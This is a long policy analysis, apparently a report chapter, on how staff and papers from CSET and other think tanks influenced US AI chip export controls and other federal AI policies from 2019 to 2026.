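The clearest attempt to repeat what CSET did is the Center for Technology and Statecraft, which Khan launched in 2026 as an affiliate of the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that promotes innovation. He thought companies and foundations were hiring so many AI specialists that few were left to do long research projects in think tanks. On ChinaTalk he said the centre would work on questions that would matter in one to three years. He expected important decisions about AI to continue for five to ten years, and doubted some people's prediction that the decisive choices would come within a year because AI would by then do AI research by itself.

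The centre concentrates on the physical supply chain, from the machines that make chips to robots. Khan argued that such research stays useful longer than research on AI models, because factories and machines change slowly enough for an analyst to predict a policy's effects. One of his researchers works only on robotics, which Khan believed fewer than half a dozen people in Washington were thinking about deeply.

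Its first major report covers immersion lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon with deep ultraviolet light. They are an older technology than the extreme ultraviolet machines used to make the newest chips. The report projects that if exports of the older machines stopped now, China might make about one-hundredth as many AI chips as the United States by the mid-2030s. The projection depends on how quickly Chinese companies can build their own machines, which is hard to predict over ten years. Khan studied the same machines at CSET and has since been an official, so he now knows which objections other agencies will raise, but he also has his own decisions to defend. He hopes that some of his staff will follow him into government.

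Not all the newer groups grew out of CSET or CNAS. *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) described several that had appeared within months of each other, most of them with links to effective altruism. Eric Gastfriend, who ran a telehealth company, was funding Americans for Responsible Innovation himself. Daniel Colson, a technology entrepreneur, started the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute with money from anonymous donors in technology and finance, and planned to lobby. Gastfriend had co-founded a student group for effective altruism at Harvard, and Colson had helped run a project to create such groups at every college. Neither had to work at an established think tank first. By then a new organisation could take its polling straight to members of Congress, and Colson's had met two dozen of them in about two months.

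### Whether the rate was high

Some movement from think tanks into government is normal. CNAS sent people to the Biden administration from programmes that had little to do with AI. Kurt Campbell, its co-founder, coordinated Asia policy at the NSC, Ely Ratner, its director of studies, became an assistant secretary of defense, and Victoria Nuland, a former chief executive, became an under secretary of state. Kathleen Hicks of CSIS became deputy secretary of defense. Rush Doshi went from Brookings to the NSC to work on China. These posts were all at least as senior as Buchanan's or Khan's first ones.

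A proper comparison would list every researcher at CSET, CNAS, CSIS and Brookings on one date, such as mid-2020, count those who joined the executive branch in the next two years, and separate newcomers from people returning to government. No such count seems to exist. CSET counted 41 new colleagues in 2023 alone, so the few well-known officials from CSET come from a much larger group than its 2019 team.

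The comparison would also have to allow for timing. CSET's first researchers had been working for about two years when Biden took office, and his NSC was setting up a new directorate for technology. A new office that needs people who understand chips and AI will hire from the few places that employ them. CSET's rate would therefore be high even if nobody there had planned it, although Open Philanthropy did plan to prepare people for such posts.

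The concentration of staff is better evidence than the rate. Buchanan named five people, including himself, when he recalled the small group that arrived in 2021 already convinced that computing power was important. All but Chris McGuire appear on CSET's early team page. Buchanan was naming the people he remembered, not giving a full staff list, but four people who agree can matter a great deal in an office that small.

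The posts did not give even them the power to decide policy. Buchanan said his own view was always "maximalist" and that Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had to balance it against concerns that Buchanan didn't have to consider.

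## From think tank papers to the 2022 chip export controls

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the machines that make advanced chips. CSET researchers had been publishing on both subjects for almost three years, and some of them had since joined the White House staff. Their papers, the speech that prepared the ground for the rule, and the rule are public, so anyone can compare what the researchers recommended with what the government did.

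### Why computing power became the lever

An AI system needs data, algorithms that learn from the data, and compute to run them. A government trying to slow another country's AI will struggle to withhold data or algorithms, because researchers publish many of their algorithms, data sets are easy to copy, and China has plenty of data and able programmers. Chips are easier to control because they are physical goods. Training a large system takes thousands of them, the manufacturer knows how many it has sold, and customs officers can stop a shipment. In April 2020 Saif Khan and Alexander Mann concluded in CSET's *AI Chips* that general-purpose AI software, data sets and algorithms were poor targets for controls, which left hardware as the remaining target.

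Khan and Mann also explained why ordinary chips are no substitute. The general-purpose processor in a laptop mostly does calculations in order. Training an AI system requires a vast number of similar calculations that don't depend on one another, so AI chips do many at once. They also use less precise numbers, which require fewer transistors, the tiny switches that do a chip's work. Khan and Mann equated a thousandfold gain in efficiency from such specialisation with 26 years of improvement in ordinary chips. Older chips also use more electricity because their transistors are larger. By their estimate, a developer with older AI chips would face costs and delays at least ten times as great. A country without new chips could still do AI research but would find the largest systems very hard to afford.

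OpenAI estimated that the compute used to train leading AI systems rose 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. Ben Buchanan told ChinaTalk that the strongest technical signal of the period was probably the 2020 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues on how AI performance improves with compute.

The supply of advanced chips also passes through very few companies. An American firm such as Nvidia designs a chip, and a factory, or fab, in Taiwan or South Korea makes it with machines from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. Engineers label each generation of chips by a transistor size in nanometres (nm), and each smaller size costs more to reach. In *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, Khan and Flynn (2020) counted 94 companies that could make or planned to make chips at 180 nm, but only three at 5 nm: Intel, Samsung and Taiwan's TSMC. The most concentrated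 stage is lithography, the printing of the circuits. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the extreme ultraviolet machines used for the smallest transistors, and only ASML and Nikon of Japan sell the next most advanced type, immersion machines.

CSET called such places chokepoints. In his first paper, Khan cited two sources for the idea: work on strategic assets by Allan Dafoe of Oxford and Jeffrey Ding, and an article by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman on how governments use their control of central points in global networks to cut off adversaries.

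Other researchers had also recognized that compute mattered. CNAS had listed it as a source of national power in 2018, and in *Competing in Artificial Intelligence Chips* (2020), Dieter Ernst called advanced chips the third component of success in AI, after data and algorithms. Ernst was writing for a Canadian think tank and had done his fieldwork in cooperation with Tsinghua University in Beijing. CSET added detail about which machines mattered, who made them and where a government might set limits.

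### What the papers recommended

In *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States*, Khan (2019) called lithography the main chokepoint for China. He thought that if the United States, Japan and the Netherlands all withheld their advanced machines, Chinese fabs would eventually make nothing better than 90 nm chips, while leading AI chips needed 16 nm or less. The legal basis largely existed, since the United States already required licences for lithography machines capable of 45 nm or less. Officials often granted these licences, so a stricter policy could mainly mean denying them.

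Khan also listed the drawbacks. Applied Materials, the largest American toolmaker, earned 30 percent of its revenue in China. Toolmakers might move operations abroad, as satellite companies had done after earlier controls, and China might retaliate. He left weighing these effects to a later paper. That same month, CNAS's *The American AI Century* recommended joint controls on chipmaking machines.

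In April 2020, Khan and his colleague Carrick Flynn argued in a Brookings paper that the three governments "can and should" restrict the machines. Without the machines, China would have to keep importing chips, and sellers could refuse to supply its armed forces and surveillance agencies. If Chinese fabs caught up, China would no longer need those imports, and democracies would lose that leverage.

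Khan and Flynn wanted to keep selling chips to China for peaceful commercial purposes, because a ban would give Chinese fabs the customers they lacked. They estimated that export controls on chipmaking machines would cut China's share of the world's chipmaking capacity from 15.2 to 10.6 percent, or from 3 to 0.2 percent after adjusting for quality. They expected toolmakers to lose little in the long run, since the world would need the same number of chips wherever companies made them.

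Buchanan's article *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong*, published in *Foreign Affairs* that summer, was less specific. He asked policymakers to consider spending more on research, limiting exports of certain chips or chipmaking machines, and helping university researchers who could no longer afford enough compute. He had doubts about restricting chips because a lack of Western competition might help China's own industry in the long run. He thought limiting exports of the machines was the most promising option, but that there was little time to do it.

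The fullest plan came in January 2021. Khan (2021), in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, arranged his options in order, and a companion paper, *The Semiconductor Supply Chain*, described each stage of production and where the United States and its allies had most leverage:

- First, slow the construction of advanced fabs in China by refusing licences for machines, materials and some design software.
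- If that fails, slow the improvement of Chinese chip design by restricting software and designs.
- If China stays dependent on imports, stop its armed forces, supercomputer centres and human rights violators from buying advanced chips, and keep selling to everyone else.

Khan compared four possible thresholds for a ban on chipmaking machines. A ban on machines for 45 nm and below would hurt China most but would put an estimated $9.6 billion of equipment sales in 2021 at risk. At 16 nm the figure was only $1.1 billion, and the best chips outside the ban would still be five times as costly as the most advanced ones. A ban at 5 nm would cost toolmakers nothing and achieve little. Khan thought a ban at 28 or 16 nm would remain effective for longer than one at 45 nm.

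He repeated the 2020 advice on chips more forcefully. China's private companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on American and allied chips, while the Chinese state was subsidizing the industry by about $15 billion a year. He wrote that broad controls "could severely and irreparably harm the U.S. semiconductor industry".

Khan also proposed AI governance in the strict sense. Exporters would report who was buying AI chips, which kinds and how many. Governments could then act against buyers who were building military AI, or who developed AI so carelessly that rivals might cut corners on safety to keep up. This proposal is the closest the papers came to addressing the fears about accidents and races that had led Open Philanthropy to fund CSET.

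### Inside the Biden administration

The small group that brought these ideas to the White House in 2021 couldn't issue export controls, because the Commerce Department issues those. In mid-2021 Jake Sullivan set up a directorate for advanced chips, quantum computing and similar technologies, according to a WIRED report quoted in Slashdot's *Who's Winning America's 'Tech War' With China?*

Work on the rule seems to have sped up in the spring of 2022. Alan Estevez had just arrived at Commerce to run export controls when Tarun Chhabra and Jason Matheny told him over breakfast that they were planning something big and would need his help, he recalled in WIRED's *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China's AI Future*. Over the next six months the government gave up its old aim of keeping China one or two generations behind in chips.

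Estevez remembered that the White House wanted to restrict more items, while Commerce, which is also responsible for promoting economic growth, wanted a narrower rule. Several former officials told WIRED that Chhabra's skill in dealing with the bureaucracy was central to the result. Near the end of Biden's term, Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, called trying to hold China back "a fool's errand" and the controls "speed bumps".

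Sullivan explained the change publicly before the rule appeared. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), a speech to the Special Competitive Studies Project on 16 September, he described the old policy as a "sliding scale" that let the United States stay only a couple of generations ahead. For foundational technologies such as advanced logic chips, which do calculations, and memory chips, he said, "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible". He also said that the controls imposed on Russia that year had forced it to use chips from dishwashers in military equipment. He concluded that export controls could impose costs on an adversary and, over time, weaken its forces, as well as prevent sales.

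The rule of 7 October had four main parts:

- Exporters needed a licence to sell China chips above a set level of performance. Nvidia's A100, then widely used to train AI, was above it, according to Axios' *How the U.S. is trying to stay ahead of China in the AI race* (2023).
- The same limit covered chips that foreign companies made with American technology, so TSMC could not supply them either. Lawyers call this the foreign direct product rule.
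- Toolmakers needed a licence to equip Chinese fabs that made logic chips at 16 or 14 nm or below, or advanced memory chips.
- American citizens and residents needed a licence to help such fabs.

The rule also restricted supplies to Chinese supercomputers. Nordin (2023), writing for a Stockholm institute, contrasted its coverage of the whole supply chain with the Trump administration's erratic treatment of individual Chinese companies. Transformer reported that the October 2022 controls also covered model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, but the government didn't try to control those until January 2025.

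### How closely the rule followed the papers

Khan's policy brief of January 2021 is detailed enough for a comparison point by point.

| Subject | Khan's recommendation | Rule of October 2022 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines for Chinese fabs | Refuse licences for advanced machines | Commerce normally refuses licences for Chinese-owned advanced fabs | Match |
| Cut-off for logic chips | 28 or 16 nm as the more lasting choices | 16 or 14 nm | Match |
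| Allied companies' fabs in China | Exempt those that obey the controls | Commerce decides case by case | Partial match |
| Sales of advanced chips | Allow peaceful commercial use; refuse military and other state buyers | Commerce requires a licence whatever the use, and normally refuses Chinese buyers | Difference |
| Chips made abroad | Prefer joint controls; use the American rule sparingly | The American rule applies immediately | Difference |
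| Allies | Control machines together | The United States acts first | Difference |
| Help from Americans | Control technical data, partly to prevent repairs | Americans need a licence to assist advanced Chinese fabs | Rule goes further |
| Renting chips through cloud services | Vet large purchases | No control | Omission |
| Unsafe AI development | Monitor chip buyers and act against careless developers | No provision | Omission |

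The controls on machines follow the paper closely, including the threshold, but the controls on chips go against it. CSET's researchers had advised the government to keep allowing sales to ordinary Chinese companies, and the rule stopped sales of the best AI chips to them. CNAS (2023) described this as a bet that damaging China's abilities now was worth more than keeping leverage for later. Khan and Flynn had argued in 2020 for keeping leverage.

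Buchanan's statement that his view was always "maximalist" is also hard to reconcile with the doubts about chip controls in his own article. He may have meant only the debates inside the government. But GPT-3 had appeared just before he published, and the group had two more years to watch compute grow in importance before the rule came out. They seem to have either changed their advice once in office or gone further than they had been willing to in print. Either way, the group's experience mattered more than the text of the CSET papers, and a researcher who had read only those papers would have predicted a milder rule.

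Khan had pointed out the lack of controls on cloud services. A Chinese company can rent time on chips in a foreign data centre, and export law doesn't apply because no chip crosses a border. The Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductors and Artificial Intelligence* noted that the rules left Chinese AI firms free to train models this way, inside or outside China.

### Explanations that don't need CSET

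The first Trump administration had already used most of the tools. In 2018, Buchanan wrote, it pressed the Netherlands to block the export to China of an advanced ASML machine that cost about $150 million. The Dutch government let the export licence lapse in 2019, before CSET had published anything on chips. In 2020 Commerce extended American controls to chips that foreign fabs made for the Chinese company Huawei with American equipment or software, and TSMC complied. Khan cited this as evidence that the method worked. His 2021 paper partly described existing practice and proposed applying it to a whole industry.

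These precedents make some tightening under Biden likely even without CSET, but they don't explain a rule based on a chip's performance. The Huawei measures punished a company, and extending them would mean listing more companies. A limit on how much computing a chip can do follows more naturally from the belief that compute itself matters, which is what Buchanan's group had come to argue.

Congress was pushing in the same direction. It had passed the new export control statute in 2018, and in 2021 the NSCAI recommended tighter controls on chipmaking machines. But Congress did not write the technical thresholds, and a general wish to be tough on China could have led to many other measures. Sullivan's remarks on Russia point to another cause, the war in Ukraine, which gave officials a recent example of allied controls hurting a large economy just as they were designing the rule.

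Buchanan told ChinaTalk that officials gave military reasons for the controls, citing nuclear weapons and code-breaking, which depend on powerful chips. He said these reasons were all true and that the policy didn't need any assumption about AGI. Critics are sceptical. According to Transformer, fear of AGI partly drove the policy, and The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* links the controls to a belief that China might gain a lasting advantage by reaching AGI first.

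The papers support Buchanan on one point, that officials didn't invent the military case afterwards. Khan and Flynn listed cryptography, hypersonic weapons and nuclear design as uses of advanced chips in April 2020. But the A100's main market was AI, and Buchanan says the group's convictions concerned AI and compute. The public reasons were real and probably sufficient, though they leave out what most interested the people who pushed for the rule. According to Transformer, the administration became seriously concerned with AGI after ChatGPT's release, and so after the rule.

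### The CHIPS Act

Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act two months before the export rule. Buchanan distinguishes between the two, which people often discuss together. He called the Act a supply chain policy that a person could support without believing in very powerful AI. He did not take credit for it and said that Chhabra and Khan deserved a great deal of credit for their work on it.

The Act provides about $52 billion to bring chip manufacturing back to the United States and fund research. Khan's 2021 paper gives the reasons for such a law. Only about 10 percent of the world's chipmaking capacity was in the United States, Nvidia and AMD relied on foreign fabs for their best chips, and the Pentagon might not be able to get the most advanced chips in a crisis. Khan recommended financial incentives for new American fabs and research money for companies that lost sales to export controls.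 But CSET was joining an existing campaign, since members of Congress had introduced the CHIPS for America Act in 2020, and Khan cited it.

Sullivan nonetheless described the Act and the controls as parts of one strategy, and said his staff had worked with Congress on terms that stop subsidised companies from making certain investments in China. The Atlantic Council's *US-China Semiconductor Standoff* (2023) also treated them as a single turn towards competition. The think tanks' part in the controls is much easier to trace, because the executive branch could issue them alone, while the Act needed votes from members who cared about factories in their states.

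### Changes to the rule up to 2026

The allies joined about half a year later. Japan announced controls on chipmaking machines and materials in May 2023, and the Netherlands announced its own on machines in June, according to IAPS's *Introduction to AI chip making in China*.

Nvidia meanwhile designed chips for China that fell just under the American limit, which applied only to chips that exceeded thresholds for both calculating speed and the speed of the connections between chips. The new chips kept most of their calculating speed but had slower connections. In October 2023 Commerce replaced the connection test with one based on performance density, roughly how much computing a chip does for its size, and Nvidia could no longer sell these chips to China without a licence. It then designed a weaker model, the H20.

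In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a second and much broader rule in its last days. Programmable Mutter's *America's Plan to Control Global AI* describes how the rule divided countries into three groups: close allies such as Norway and Ireland could buy chips fairly freely, China and some others remained cut off, and most of the world fell in between. The rule also covered the weights of the most advanced models. Nvidia and the European Union objected. Mathis's *Will Biden's AI rules keep the genie in the bottle?* quotes an analyst who warned that developers in Africa, Asia and South America might turn to Chinese chips.

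In May 2025 the Trump administration's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the January 2025 AI diffusion rule, before most of its requirements took effect. The Washington Examiner later reported, in an article about Buchanan's part in restricting chip sales to China, that Trump had "rescinded the rule restricting chip exports", which readers could easily take to mean the October 2022 rule. The 2022 controls, as amended, remained in force. According to IFP's *The H20 Problem*, the government told Nvidia in spring 2025 that H20 sales broke the limits on supplying supercomputers, which date from 2022.

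The administration then began to negotiate over enforcement. That summer it let H20 sales resume in return for a share of the revenue. A former official told The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) that export controls "aren't in vogue", and the magazine reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was making deals directly with the president. In December 2025 Trump announced that he would approve licences for the H200, a much more powerful chip than the A100 that Biden had blocked. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent* quotes Sullivan as saying, "This decision is nuts". The legal restriction survived, since the H200 still needed a licence, but the president was now willing to lift it for a chip that the 2022 rule would have kept from China.

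Biden's officials had promised strong protection for a small number of technologies. In *Rethinking the "Small Yard, High Fence" Framework*, Paul Triolo argues that the controls gradually spread to large parts of the chip and computing industries. The list of restricted goods grew, but under Trump the most valuable items on it became easier to buy.

### Whether the controls worked

The answer depends partly on the aim. Khan and Flynn wanted China to remain a customer, Sullivan wanted the largest possible lead, and Raimondo expected only to slow China down.

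By one rough measure, China's lag in chipmaking hardly changed. In April 2020, Khan and Flynn put China's best fab about half a decade behind the most advanced ones. In December 2024, Axios' *Biden ratchets up AI chip war with China* put the best Chinese chips about five years behind. The two estimates don't measure quite the same thing, and China might have narrowed the gap without the export controls. But its chipmaking had neither collapsed nor recovered quickly.

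Khan had predicted in 2021 that China's advanced capacity would freeze or shrink if the allies controlled chipmaking machines, but it grew. In 2023 Huawei sold a phone with a 7 nm chip made by SMIC, China's leading chipmaker. Khan's forecast assumed joint controls on immersion lithography, and the allies adopted only part of what he proposed. Jordan Schneider pointed out to Buchanan that exports of chipmaking equipment to China had doubled after the controls. Commerce might restrict one fab while the same company's fab across the street could still buy equipment. Buchanan agreed that the government could have taken a tougher approach by applying the foreign direct product rule to the machines, which would have stopped almost all sales, instead of negotiating with the Dutch and Japanese. He would also have restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, earlier.

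Supporters of the controls can point to the gap in compute between American and Chinese companies. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, wrote in Foreign Affairs that American companies hold roughly 70 percent of the world's AI compute and Chinese companies about 10 percent. American companies were also spending far more on data centres, so the controls can't account for the whole gap. But the controls did keep Chinese firms that had the money from buying the best chips.

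Opponents argue that the controls built the industry they were meant to hold back. *How The Biden Administration Built China's AI Industry*, published in the opinion newsletter The Dossier, cites Huawei's expected revenue from AI chips of $12 billion in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025. Some of this growth was coming anyway, because China had planned long before the rule to meet 80 percent of its own demand by 2030. But customers who couldn't buy from Nvidia had a reason to buy from Huawei. Khan and Flynn had warned about this effect when they advised against a general ban on chips, so the criticism applies mostly to the part of the rule that CSET hadn't recommended.

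Supporters of chip sales now use CSET's old argument for keeping China dependent on imported technology. RealClearMarkets' *Better for China To Be Reliant On Us Than Self-Sufficient* (2025) recommends selective licences that maintain China's dependence on American technology, and David Sacks wanted Chinese AI to run on American chips. Khan and Flynn would have let China buy chips only if it were denied the machines to make its own. If the United States sells both, China can use imported chips while it learns to make its own. Chhabra told ChinaTalk that the problem was how long the United States and its allies could control the technology before China produced its own.

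The Brookings article, by contrast, argues that strict controls make sense mainly if superintelligence is close, and that progress had reached a plateau. The plateau claim looks weak after the advances of 2026, and the argument about superintelligence doesn't answer Buchanan's point that the military case for controls never depended on it. The objection about lost sales still holds, because chip companies use their profits to pay for the next generation of chips.

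Khan had listed retaliation among the drawbacks in 2019, and by 2024 China had imposed restrictions of its own in response. Xi Jinping had also told Biden he would not "sit back and watch". McFaul, a former American ambassador to Russia, accepts that the controls led China to invest more in chips and to retaliate, but still thinks the most advanced chips are worth withholding.

AI researchers are most interested in how the controls affected the gap between the best American and Chinese models. Khan told ChinaTalk in 2026 that people commonly put the American lead at about eight months, but that its causes were poorly understood. American companies might be training larger models, and Chinese companies might be catching up partly through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Without knowing how much each of these matters, nobody can say how long the lead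 would have been if the chips had stayed on sale.

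## Government AI policy that came by other routes

Former CSET staff can reasonably claim some of the credit for the 2022 chip controls. But chips were the subject they knew best, so the controls are a poor guide to how far their influence reached. Five other federal policies, from administrations of both parties, give a wider view.

| Policy | Who drafted it | Where they came from | Link to CSET or CNAS |
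|---|---|---|---|
| NSCAI final report, March 2021 | 15 commissioners and their staff | Technology companies, defence, intelligence, universities | Leaders of both served on the commission |
| *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, October 2022 | White House science office | Civil rights policy and research on algorithmic fairness | None known |
| AI Risk Management Framework, January 2023 | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Measurement and technical standards | CSET advised NIST on testing AI |
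| Executive order on AI, October 2023 | White House staff, reportedly with help from RAND | Security, domestic policy, civil rights | Former CSET staff at the White House and RAND |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | White House science office, mainly Dean Ball | Trump's advisers | No known drafter; some shared ideas |

### The National Security Commission on AI

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in 2018 to advise it and the president. Members of Congress nominated 12 of the 15 commissioners, the Pentagon two and the Commerce Department one, according to Simonite's *This Group Pushed More AI in US Security* (2021). Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was chair, and Robert Work of CNAS was vice chair. Other commissioners came from Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google, which were competing for Pentagon cloud contracts. *Googlers headline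 new commission on AI and national security* (2019) pointed out that Google in effect had two seats, only months after it had declined to renew its Maven contract.

Three of the 15 commissioners had ties to the think tanks: Work, Jason Matheny, and Andrew Moore, who co-chaired the CNAS task force. But Matheny owed his seat to his government career. The government announced the commissioners on 18 January 2019, about six weeks before Georgetown announced CSET, and press coverage described him as the former head of IARPA. Work, too, was better known as a former deputy secretary of defense than as an adviser to CNAS.

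The think tanks also contributed to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence at a lower level. The commission's *Staff List* names about 60 outside contributors. At least five had worked on the CNAS task force (Paul Scharre, Michael Horowitz, Elsa Kania, Brendan McCord and Kathleen Fisher), and Andrew Imbrie later wrote for CSET with Helen Toner. The commission's researchers included a Christopher McGuire, almost certainly the same person who was the only member of Ben Buchanan's small White House group not to have come through CSET. The commission therefore gave people interested in compute another way into the Biden administration. Its executive director, Bajraktari, wrote in *Letter from the Executive Director* that federal agencies also lent it civilian and military staff.

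The final report, published in March 2021, ran to 756 pages and included draft bills and executive orders that officials could copy. The commissioners wanted the government to double its non-defence spending on AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. They also wanted the Pentagon's spending to rise from about $1.5 billion to $8 billion by 2025 (Peterson, 2021, *AI Advocates Seek Vast Expansion of New National Initiative*). This went beyond CNAS's earlier proposal of $25 billion a year in total by 2025, which had already looked ambitious.

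Congress was much more willing to adopt the commission's organisational proposals than its budget. By the commission's count, 19 of its recommendations went into the defence act that Congress approved in December 2020, three months before the final report. One made the head of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center report directly to the deputy secretary of defense. Another told the Pentagon to use an existing exchange programme to bring in AI specialists from technology companies. According to The Batch's *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear* (2021), others covered testing recruits for computational thinking and training personnel officers to find AI talent.

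Two members of the House, Jim Langevin, a Democrat, and Elise Stefanik, a Republican, hoped to put more of the proposals into the next year's act, MeriTalk reported. CNAS's *FY2022 National Defense Authorization Act* (2021) welcomed the result, including new career paths for digital specialists and a pilot scheme for buying technology faster. It regretted that Congress had left out stronger recruitment measures, more money for research infrastructure and an academy to train technologists for government. Congress also created a body for biotechnology modelled on the commission.

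Non-defence funding never came close to $32 billion. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which became law on 1 January 2021 as part of the defence act, authorised a little more than $1 billion a year for three civilian agencies, rising modestly over five years.

Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute, who had helped organise the protests against Maven at Google, called the commission "an extraordinarily conflicted quasi-government body". Bajraktari replied that most commissioners did not come from the technology industry and that lawmakers and agencies had appointed them. Martijn Rasser of CNAS praised the commission's "concrete, strategic plan", but his colleagues had helped write it, so his approval is no more independent than the commission's citation of CSET.

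The privacy group EPIC complained in *AI Commission Report Recommends Key Safeguards* (2021) that the commissioners proposed no substantive limits on AI use for Congress to enact, though they did recommend risk assessments of federal AI systems, an independent auditor and a task force to consider legal restrictions. EPIC had sued the commission and obtained many of its documents, although the government blacked out the details of the commissioners' financial disclosures.

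### Schmidt's own network

The commission closed on 1 October 2021. Four days later Schmidt announced a private successor, the Special Competitive Studies Project, with Bajraktari as chief executive and Work on its board. Schmidt took the idea from a project that Nelson Rockefeller set up in 1956 and Henry Kissinger led. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, Kissinger's group called for an urgent military and nuclear build-up, and historians credit the group with influencing American Cold War strategy.

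Schmidt could reach officials without Open Philanthropy. He supported staff in the White House science office, and Jake Sullivan gave a speech to his Special Competitive Studies Project in 2022. But his network was never separate from CNAS. He spoke at its 2017 summit, Work was his vice chair, and Rasser later joined the Special Competitive Studies Project. His influence is therefore a strong alternative explanation for policies that critics attribute to CSET, but a weak one for those they attribute to CNAS.

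### The AI Bill of Rights

The White House science office released the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* on 4 October 2022, three days before the Commerce Department issued the chip rule. The office's leaders, Eric Lander and Alondra Nelson, had proposed it a year earlier in a *Wired* essay, which the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (2021) republished. They suggested that the government might refuse to buy technology that violated people's rights, impose the same standard on its contractors, or adopt new laws.

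Nelson, a sociologist, led the work, and *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (Nelson, Friedler and Fields-Meyer, 2022) announced the result. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University, who advised the team, had both studied how algorithms discriminate, and neither had come to AI through the study of China or weapons.

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) covers any automated system that could significantly affect people's rights, opportunities or access to essential services. It has five principles:

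- Developers should test systems before use and show that they are safe and effective.
- Systems should not discriminate, and independent evaluators should check.
- Systems should collect only the data they need, and people should be free from unchecked surveillance.
- People should know when a system is in use and why it reached a result that affects them.
- People should be able to opt out where appropriate, and to reach a human who can fix mistakes.

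The office held six public discussions with partners including EPIC, New America and the Mozilla Foundation. The speakers included a legal aid lawyer, a tenants' representative from a New York apartment complex and Timnit Gebru, a prominent critic of bias in AI. The office also received 130 responses to a request for information on biometric technology, such as face recognition. They came from civil rights groups and the Teamsters union, as well as Microsoft, Palantir and Clearview AI, according to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Neither CSET nor CNAS appears among the hosts, speakers or respondents, though Georgetown does, through its law school's Center on Privacy & Technology.

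CSET's only visible link to the principles is indirect. Nelson's team stated that the principles did not limit lawful military, intelligence or police activity, and pointed readers to the Pentagon's own AI principles, which two CSET members had worked on as consultants. The two communities were in effect writing rules for different parts of the government.

The Blueprint was neither binding nor official government policy. In *Unpacking the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (Hendrix, 2022), Venkatasubramanian said that some people in the government had at first asked why the team was being so negative about technology. The Leadership Conference and more than 60 other civil rights and civil society organisations later asked the White House to make the principles binding on federal agencies.

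The NSCAI's proposals fared better partly because Congress passes a defence act every year, and members can attach small changes to it. Nelson's office had no comparable bill, and the legal protections it described would have needed new laws on subjects that divided the parties.

### NIST's risk framework

NIST is a Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and technical standards. Its AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, is a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. It divides risk management into four tasks: setting up responsibilities, identifying where a system could do harm, measuring the risks, and deciding what to do about them. A bank that screens loan applicants with AI, for example, could use the framework to decide who is accountable for errors and how to check for discrimination.

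NIST's work on AI began with Congress. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119* traces to the defence act, called on NIST to support standards and reduce risks to safety, privacy and security. Peterson reported that the initiative act projected $93 million a year for the agency by fiscal year 2025. NIST's staff consulted the public and revised their drafts before publication. NIST's *AI Congressional Mandates, Executive Orders and Actions* attributes the agency's AI work to orders from Congress and presidents and to the needs of industry, researchers and other agencies.

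CSET's advice to NIST on testing and standards was consistent with the framework, but so was advice from industry and civil society. The framework sets no numerical limits and creates no testing facility, so it contains nothing as distinctive as Saif Khan's proposed threshold for chipmaking machines. The NSCAI may have helped create interest in the initiative, since its early recommendations were in the same defence act. But the commission's final report asked Congress to go far beyond the initiative, so the initiative can hardly have been the programme the commissioners wanted.

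### Biden's executive order and RAND

President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October 2023, brought together the two discussions that had run separately since 2016. It required developers of the most powerful systems, initially defined as models that took more than 10^26 calculations to train, to tell the government about their safety tests. No company was then known to have used that many. The order also told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models.

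These parts resemble Khan's January 2021 proposal that governments monitor who was buying AI chips and vet large purchases of cloud computing. The 2022 chip rule had included neither. Buchanan was the White House's special adviser on AI when the order came out, so he was well placed to bring these ideas into the text.

Other parts of the order dealt with discrimination in housing, hiring and public benefits. In August the Center for Democracy & Technology (2023) had published a letter asking the White House to turn the Blueprint's principles into regulations. An article in The Conversation linked the order to the Blueprint and described civil rights as central to it. Nelson's team had no binding power in 2022, but other officials could use its text a year later.

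RAND's part in the order is harder to determine. Matheny had mentioned it to his staff, and Senator Cruz later asked about it. Before the order appeared, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy had given RAND $5.5 million in April 2023 for research on the risks of advanced AI and $10 million in May for work on biosecurity, both to spend at Matheny's discretion. RAND's spokesman said the money had no bearing on its recommendations.

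The reporting also shows that RAND researchers wanted advanced AI to be licensed. In April Jeff Alstott, who had worked with Matheny in the White House, circulated a detailed licensing plan, which he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He described it as "not a RAND report" and asked recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND explained that the plan was unfinished. Matheny also recommended licensing to the House science committee and in the *Washington Post*.

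The order required companies to report on their systems, but they did not need a license to build them. Reporting is a much weaker measure than licensing, though a president would have struggled to impose general licensing without Congress. RAND staff may have supplied some of the order's wording or the analysis behind it, but their public and private advice shows that they did not get the policy they most wanted.

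### Trump's AI Action Plan

President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. His replacement strategy, *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, followed in July. Mounk describes Dean Ball, then a senior policy adviser in the White House science office, as its "primary staff drafter". Ball came from the Mercatus Center, a free-market think tank at George Mason University, and had no known position at CSET or CNAS.

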